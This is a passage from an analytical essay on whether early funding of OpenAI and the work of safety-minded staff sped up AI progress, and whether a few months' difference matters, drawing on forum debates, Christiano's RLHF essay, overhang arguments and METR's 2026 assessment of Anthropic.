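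His argument relied on the billion dollars, but most of that money never arrived, so OpenAI had good reason to want the cash. It could also have wanted the approval of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. People who respected Open Philanthropy's judgement might have become more willing to work for OpenAI or recommend it to friends.

The question of whether someone can join a lab's board without endorsing the lab came up again in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, nine years after Open Philanthropy had named him as an adviser. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track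 to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Readers who take that seriously are unlikely to treat his presence on the board as approval. In 2017, by contrast, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", which sounds much more like a recommendation.

### How much did safety-minded staff speed OpenAI up?

Ryan Greenblatt, now the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered endorsement the grant's main possible harm. In a 2023 forum debate he called the speed-up from the money "relatively tiny". But he thought that the work of OpenAI staff who had ties to effective altruism, or a strong concern for the distant future, had brought AI forward by six months to three years. He said that the grant wasn't the reason most of them worked there, and that his estimate was higher than those of other people he talked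 to. He guessed that having them at OpenAI was still good on balance, because of their safety work and their influence.

Greenblatt gave no calculation, so we have to work out what his estimate would require. Suppose OpenAI had 100 equally productive researchers, 20 of whom had joined because they worried about AI, and they took 36 months to reach some result. Without those 20 or any replacements, the other 80 would have needed 45 months. If OpenAI had replaced the 20 with people who were 80 percent as productive, it would have lost only about six weeks. So the number of researchers alone could explain Greenblatt's lower figure only if OpenAI had trouble replacing them. His upper figure requires that some of them did things nobody else would have done for years.

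Dario Amodei, who had pushed for the bet on scale, is the obvious candidate for someone whose absence would have slowed OpenAI. A critic argued in 2025 that he and his circle had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Losing Amodei's group could plausibly have delayed OpenAI by six months or a year. A three-year delay is harder to believe, because the record of GPT-3 and its rivals suggests that OpenAI as a whole was only one to two and a half years ahead.

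Even if Greenblatt's range is right, the grant can't have recruited Amodei and Christiano, the people who matter most to that estimate, because they were already working at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. It might have encouraged them to stay or persuaded others to join. If it accounted for one in twenty of the safety-minded staff, and each of them mattered equally, the grant's share of Greenblatt's range would be between nine days and eight weeks. That could still exceed the effect of the cash if other donors would otherwise have given most of the money.

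Donors can influence where people work. In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 329 people what had shaped their careers. They were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some worked at AI labs. A grantmaker there reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post about bringing more people into the field, that 60 percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation funded by the grantmaker's team among their four most important influences. Respondents most often named university groups (25 percent), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20 percent). Only 4 percent named Open Philanthropy itself.

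The respondents knew who was running the survey, and some of the funded organisations had helped to find them, so the 60 percent is probably too high. The survey also mainly covers influences from 2020 to 2022, after the grant had ended. It suggests that if donors drew people to OpenAI, they did so more through student groups and career advisers than through the name of a large funder.

Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, was fairly sure he would go into finance until he had a call with 80,000 Hours and spent a year doing safety internships. He then took a job at Anthropic. Recruiting someone like him adds a researcher to the field, whereas a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI only changes employer. But Nanda studies the inner workings of AI models, so hiring him doesn't necessarily make a lab's models more powerful. To make Greenblatt's estimate, we would need to know how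 many of the safety-minded staff worked on capabilities and what they would have done otherwise.

Safety research can also speed AI up. Christiano was lead author on the 2017 paper behind ChatGPT's training method. He saw the method as a step towards making AI follow people's wishes.

### Trading speed for safety

In the same debate, a critic had suggested that a 0.001 percent speed-up could outweigh the grant's benefits. Another participant responded that making the race that much faster would be an amazingly good trade if the grant also made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. Someone objected that the answer was very sensitive to the numbers, and that the true speed-up was probably far more than 0.001 percent.

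We can work out how sensitive. Let *s* be the speed-up in percent, and let *h* be how many times more harm a 1 percent speed-up does than a 1 percent gain in OpenAI's focus does good. If harm and benefit both grow in proportion, the trade is worth making when

*s* × *h* < 5.

| Speed-up | Time gained over ten years | The trade is good if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 53 minutes | 5,000 |
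| 0.1% | 3.7 days | 50 |
| 1% | 5 weeks | 5 |
| 5% | 6 months | 1 |

The last row is the low end of Greenblatt's range, and would apply only if the grant had caused the entire effect. At 0.001 percent, almost anyone who thinks alignment research is useful should accept the trade. The critic liked the argument but guessed that a 0.1 percent speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, which implies an *h* above 50. The critic also said that a decent counterargument could reverse this view.

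Nobody has measured either number, and the 5 percent is just as uncertain. It could mean 5 percent more staff, more computing or more of the leaders' attention. A lab can also put more people on alignment without making its models safer. Fowler's case against the partnership, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, starts from the premise that OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority over capabilities. Even if he is right, OpenAI might have given safety even less priority without Karnofsky.

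In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of its computing power on alignment over the next four years, and one participant said this meant the grant had been worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time, while the amount used to train models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, 20 percent of its 2023 computing power would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of what it had in 2027. Neither participant could connect the promise to Karnofsky, who had joined the board six years earlier.

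### Credit for the safety field and blame for speed

In 2026 the argument over people's careers widened to cover the whole movement to reduce AI risk. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of earlier efforts to interest people in the dangers of AI. The commenter wrote that those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far if one counts the labs, though it wasn't clear that one should. The connection has some support, since Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and people worried about AI helped to start and fund OpenAI and Anthropic.

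Another participant replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. Without that movement, governments and the public might now have far fewer people to consult who had spent years thinking about AI risk. This participant found it plausible, though not obvious, that the overall effect had still been bad. A third thought the world would probably have been worse off without the movement, facing the same dangers with less understanding of them. In the 2025 debate about Anthropic, someone accepted that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI, but saw an indirect benefit in having risk-aware companies in the lead.

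The rule about counting both sides is fair for judging whether the movement as a whole did good. It is less useful for judging a particular grant, because donors could have paid for much of the safety field without funding a frontier lab. University groups and 80,000 Hours, for example, didn't depend on Open Philanthropy's gift to OpenAI. But some benefits do depend on the labs. Nanda found his speciality at Anthropic, under a mentor who worked there, and Anthropic's founders might not have formed a safety-minded lab if they hadn't first worked together at OpenAI. Those benefits should be weighed against the speed-up and can make it worth accepting, though they don't reduce it.

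The participant who asked for equal treatment of costs and benefits also suggested judging recruitment programmes by the incentives people face where they end up. On this view, programmes do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and do good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a board member whose job is oversight may do good at a lab where a new capabilities researcher does harm. Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI a director with an oversight role, along with money and a reputation that could help it hire capabilities researchers.

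Coefficient Giving's team for this work gave away more than $150 million in 2025, five times the OpenAI grant. In an appendix, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* accepts that such spending can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting important ideas or empowering people who make the field worse, and gives Bankman-Fried as an example of serious harm. The appendix doesn't mention speeding up AI, although some of the people the team helps go on to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. One reply argued that this matters less now because so many other people and so much other money go into AI that a few more recruits can hardly change its pace.

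## Whether a shift of months matters

Even if early funding changed only when AI advances happened, its defenders still have to explain why the timing doesn't matter. A similar question came up about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), ChatGPT's training method. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his years working on RLHF at OpenAI. A reader objected that if others would have developed the method anyway, his work had made no difference. The reply in the discussion, apparently Christiano's own, was that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect anything has.

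If that is right, people who take credit for making a good result happen sooner can't dismiss a bad one by saying they only changed when it happened. But a few months could matter very little. The speedup might disappear before AI becomes dangerous or very useful, or people might have done little with the extra time if AI had arrived later.

### Whether an early gain lasts

If ideas limit AI progress, as one of OpenAI's critics thought they mostly do, a month gained in 2018 makes every later model arrive a month sooner. If chips limit progress, the next model arrives on the same date with or without the earlier gain.

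Most cases probably fall somewhere in between. If each generation of models keeps a share *f* of the previous generation's gain, a gain of *D* months shrinks after *n* generations to

*D* × *f*ⁿ.

A six-month gain shrinks to about two months after five generations if 80 percent of it carries over each time, and to less than a week if half does. Nobody has measured this fraction, *f*. It could even be above one for a while if an early success attracts investors who pay for faster growth, as ChatGPT did.

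The best recent evidence on what limits AI progress is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

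When models help to build their successors, a model that arrives early brings the later ones forward as well. But chips still hold researchers back. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much more Anthropic's researchers must be getting done for the company to move twice as fast. She now works at METR but took no part in the study. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so she assumed that their labour and their computing matter about equally. The rate of discoveries is then proportional to

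√(labour × computing).

With the same computing power, researchers have to do four times as much work to double the rate, and nine times as much to triple it. Cotra's rough guess for Anthropic is ten times as much, because ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones.

Her model also suggests how an early gain could fade. A lab that is a month ahead in ideas still has to wait for chips, and one that is a month behind has easier ideas left to find. Both effects bring progress back towards its original schedule, but AI's help with research makes a head start last.

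METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this because its understanding changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's main index covers tasks that are easy to score, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic's Mythos might owe its abilities to a jump in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. METR's finding makes that a less likely explanation for the whole year's improvement.

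METR studied one lab in 2026, however. Part of a month gained in 2018 was probably lost during the years when models could do very little AI research and labs depended more on chips and people. Whatever remained of the gain by 2025 is more likely to have lasted.

### Overhang

An early gain can also shrink because of overhang, the unused chips, ideas and money that pile up when AI develops more slowly than it could. Suppose labs normally increase their training compute fivefold each year, but all hold it constant for one year. At the end of that year, they are a factor of five behind their old schedule. They could also train much larger models than they do, because chipmakers have kept improving their chips and researchers elsewhere have kept publishing.

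Now suppose they start again and, thanks to the overhang, grow tenfold a year instead of fivefold. They halve the gap every year. After one year they are a factor of 2.5 behind, or about seven months at the old growth rate. After two years and four months they have caught up, and everything after that happens when it would have without the pause.

An early gift to a lab has the opposite effect of a pause. It lets the lab use chips and ideas that would otherwise have piled up, which leaves less room for rapid growth later. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, Google already had enough computing power to train a similar model but wasn't using it that way.

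Christiano made this argument about RLHF. He thought that without it, people would have kept underestimating language models, and progress would have been slower for a while, then abruptly faster once they noticed their mistake. He made the same argument about spending: labs that held back from larger training runs would later increase their budgets faster, from a lower starting point. He preferred that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, presumably because a company that has already spent $10 billion can't easily spend ten times as much the next year. He concluded that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

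Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so he cared about how long that period would last as well as when dangerous AI would arrive. Suppose OpenAI's early donors brought its language models forward by five months, and slower progress later offset three of those months. Dangerous AI would then arrive two months sooner, but researchers would have three more months between the first good language models and dangerous AI.

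An overhang leads to a rush only if people use it. One reader of Christiano's essay asked whether it would be better for everyone to decide at that point not to rush forward. A month earlier, Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, had made a broader case for restraint in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She pointed out that societies have slowed or given up many technologies that promised large returns, including nuclear power and human cloning. One way she listed to slow AI down was not to spend millions of dollars advancing it. Her examples show that restraint is possible, though a large stock of cheap chips would make it harder, because more companies would have the means to ignore an agreement.

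The chips might not have piled up, either. Chipmakers invest according to what they expect to sell, and a slower AI industry would have ordered fewer. This objection is fairly weak for 2018, when AI labs were minor customers and chips were improving for other reasons, but much stronger for the years after ChatGPT.

If Christiano was right that an early speedup leads to slower progress later, we might expect progress to have slowed by now, but METR found that it had sped up. This doesn't refute him, because progress might have been even faster after a slower start. But nobody can identify a period when slower progress offset the early speedup.

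### A month in 2018 and a month near the end

In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He didn't think that bringing a public awakening like the one after ChatGPT forward by a week would do major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks.

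One possible objection is that if dangerous AI arrives a week sooner, safety researchers would seem to lose the last week before it, when there are the most of them and they have the most to study. Whether they would lose that week depends on what makes their field grow.

To use invented figures, suppose 100 people worked on AI safety in 2018, 5,000 will be doing so when the most dangerous systems arrive, and faster progress in 2018 makes those systems arrive a month sooner. If people join the field because they see what AI can do, they also join a month sooner, and every later stage lasts as long as before. The world then loses a month of work by 100 people, or about eight years of one person's time. But if the field grows at the same rate regardless of AI progress, the world loses a month of work by 5,000 people, or more than 400 years of one person's time.

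The safety field seems to grow both in response to AI progress and with time. ChatGPT drew attention to AI risk, but respondents to Coefficient Giving's survey most often credited university groups and career advice, which need time to find and train people. Legislation also takes time, however quickly the models improve. Amodei has published a five-part plan for AI laws, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, but legislators still have to agree on it. So speeding up AI by a month in 2018 may have deprived the safety field of more work than Christiano's footnote suggests, but probably less than a full month's work at its later size.

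Early safety research may also have been less useful because researchers didn't know what kind of AI they were preparing for. In the forum debate about OpenAI, one participant argued that most alignment research from before people understood large language models would have been useless anyway, because researchers pictured AI as something more like an ordinary computer program. Another suggested measuring "preparation time", the time between when researchers can make real technical progress on safety and when AI can match people at most kinds of thinking. If OpenAI brought both dates forward by a year, preparation time stayed the same, but if it brought forward only the first, by speeding up language models, researchers gained a year. This second participant thought language models most likely come a fairly predictable time before human-level AI, because they are useful enough to drive the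 rest of the work.

Christiano's experience gives this some support. He had expected more advanced safety methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Extra time in 2018 would not have helped much with those methods until someone built the larger models. A reader doubted the general lesson, though, because more capable AI is also more useful to reckless people and harder to trust.

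By most accounts, a month matters far more once powerful systems are close. On 12 September 2026, Amodei urged labs to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After METR's report in November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions forward by five months. Its co-founder Eli Lifland feared that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, as quoted in The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). If he is right, a shift of two months would be between a sixth and two thirds of the time left before that happens.

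Others are less sure of the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50 percent, and worried that some people were overreacting. The same post reports that Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. That fits his 2023 essay, since he had always thought time would be most valuable when dangerous systems were close. In an earlier debate he expected labs to delay by only three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, so a month lost at that stage would be a large part of the delay anyone would accept.

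A few months can also give people time to prepare for a particular threat. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that the American lead of about seven months over Chinese models gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities. It adds that losing this lead would do more harm as models improve.

A donor from 2017 would be responsible for a lost month in 2026 only if the speedup they caused lasted nine years and the safety field did not also grow sooner along with AI. For Anthropic's first investors, who invested in 2021, the speedup would have to last only five years. Researchers could already study GPT-3 by then, so any time lost because of these investors was probably worth more than the same amount of time in 2017.

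An early success may change more than timing. The critic who argued with Christiano about ChatGPT worried most that it had drawn more companies into the race, especially Google and Microsoft, and that AI would be harder to regulate with both committed to it. Someone else replied that large companies often like rules that burden smaller competitors, and that alarming products increase public support for regulation. Either way, the success changes which companies compete and which laws they face, and delay would not reverse those changes.

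### Why a funder might deserve credit

Many people would rather have powerful AI sooner. Jensen Huang and Donald Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. The case for speed is easy to make in terms of lives saved and money gained.

About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If AI eventually led to medicines that prevented a tenth of those deaths, having them a month sooner would save 500,000 lives. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so if AI made it 10 percent larger, reaching that size a month sooner would be worth over $800 billion. If Open Philanthropy's $30 million brought those medicines forward by a day, it saved about 16,000 lives for less than $2,000 each, which few charities can match.

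Speed may also have helped people take the dangers seriously, since a rapid series of releases could alarm people who would hardly notice gradual change. One participant in the debate about OpenAI was reassured that the world had started to engage with AI risk once so many people were using language models. Another answered that the public might have become just as alarmed at the same level of capability, only later, in which case the early releases deserve no credit.

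The case for crediting funders also depends on the gain lasting. Patients benefit only if medicines developed with AI reach them sooner, and an earlier chatbot doesn't help if clinical trials or chip supplies later limit how soon those medicines arrive. A funder whose early gain faded deserves little credit or blame for speeding up AI.

Counting only the 8.2 billion or so people alive today, saving 500,000 lives is worth roughly as much as removing a 1 in 16,000 chance, or 0.006 percent, that everyone dies. A month's delay is worth having if it lowers that risk by more than 0.006 percentage points. Suppose an extra year when dangerous systems are near would lower it by one point, which many supporters of a slowdown would consider modest. Each month would then lower it by about 0.08 points, roughly fourteen times what is needed to justify the delay. But if a month in 2018 had only a fiftieth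 of that effect, it lowered the risk by less than 0.002 points, about a quarter of what was needed.

On these figures, someone could approve of OpenAI's first donors speeding AI up and still want a slowdown in 2026. Different assumptions can change that conclusion. If AI would prevent most deaths instead of a tenth of them, speed is worth several times more. If we also count the people who would never be born after a catastrophe, caution is worth vastly more. People who think a catastrophe is extremely unlikely will want to go faster at any date.

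The table shows when the timing defence works for people who worry about AI, and what credit a funder can claim from people who welcome it.

| | Worried about AI; the lost time was worth little | Worried about AI; the lost time was worth a lot | Earlier AI is good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain faded before AI became dangerous or very useful | The defence succeeds | The defence succeeds, apart from any harm done while the gain lasted | The funder deserves little credit |
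| The gain lasted | The defence mostly succeeds, because the harm is small | The defence fails | The funder needs no defence and deserves credit |
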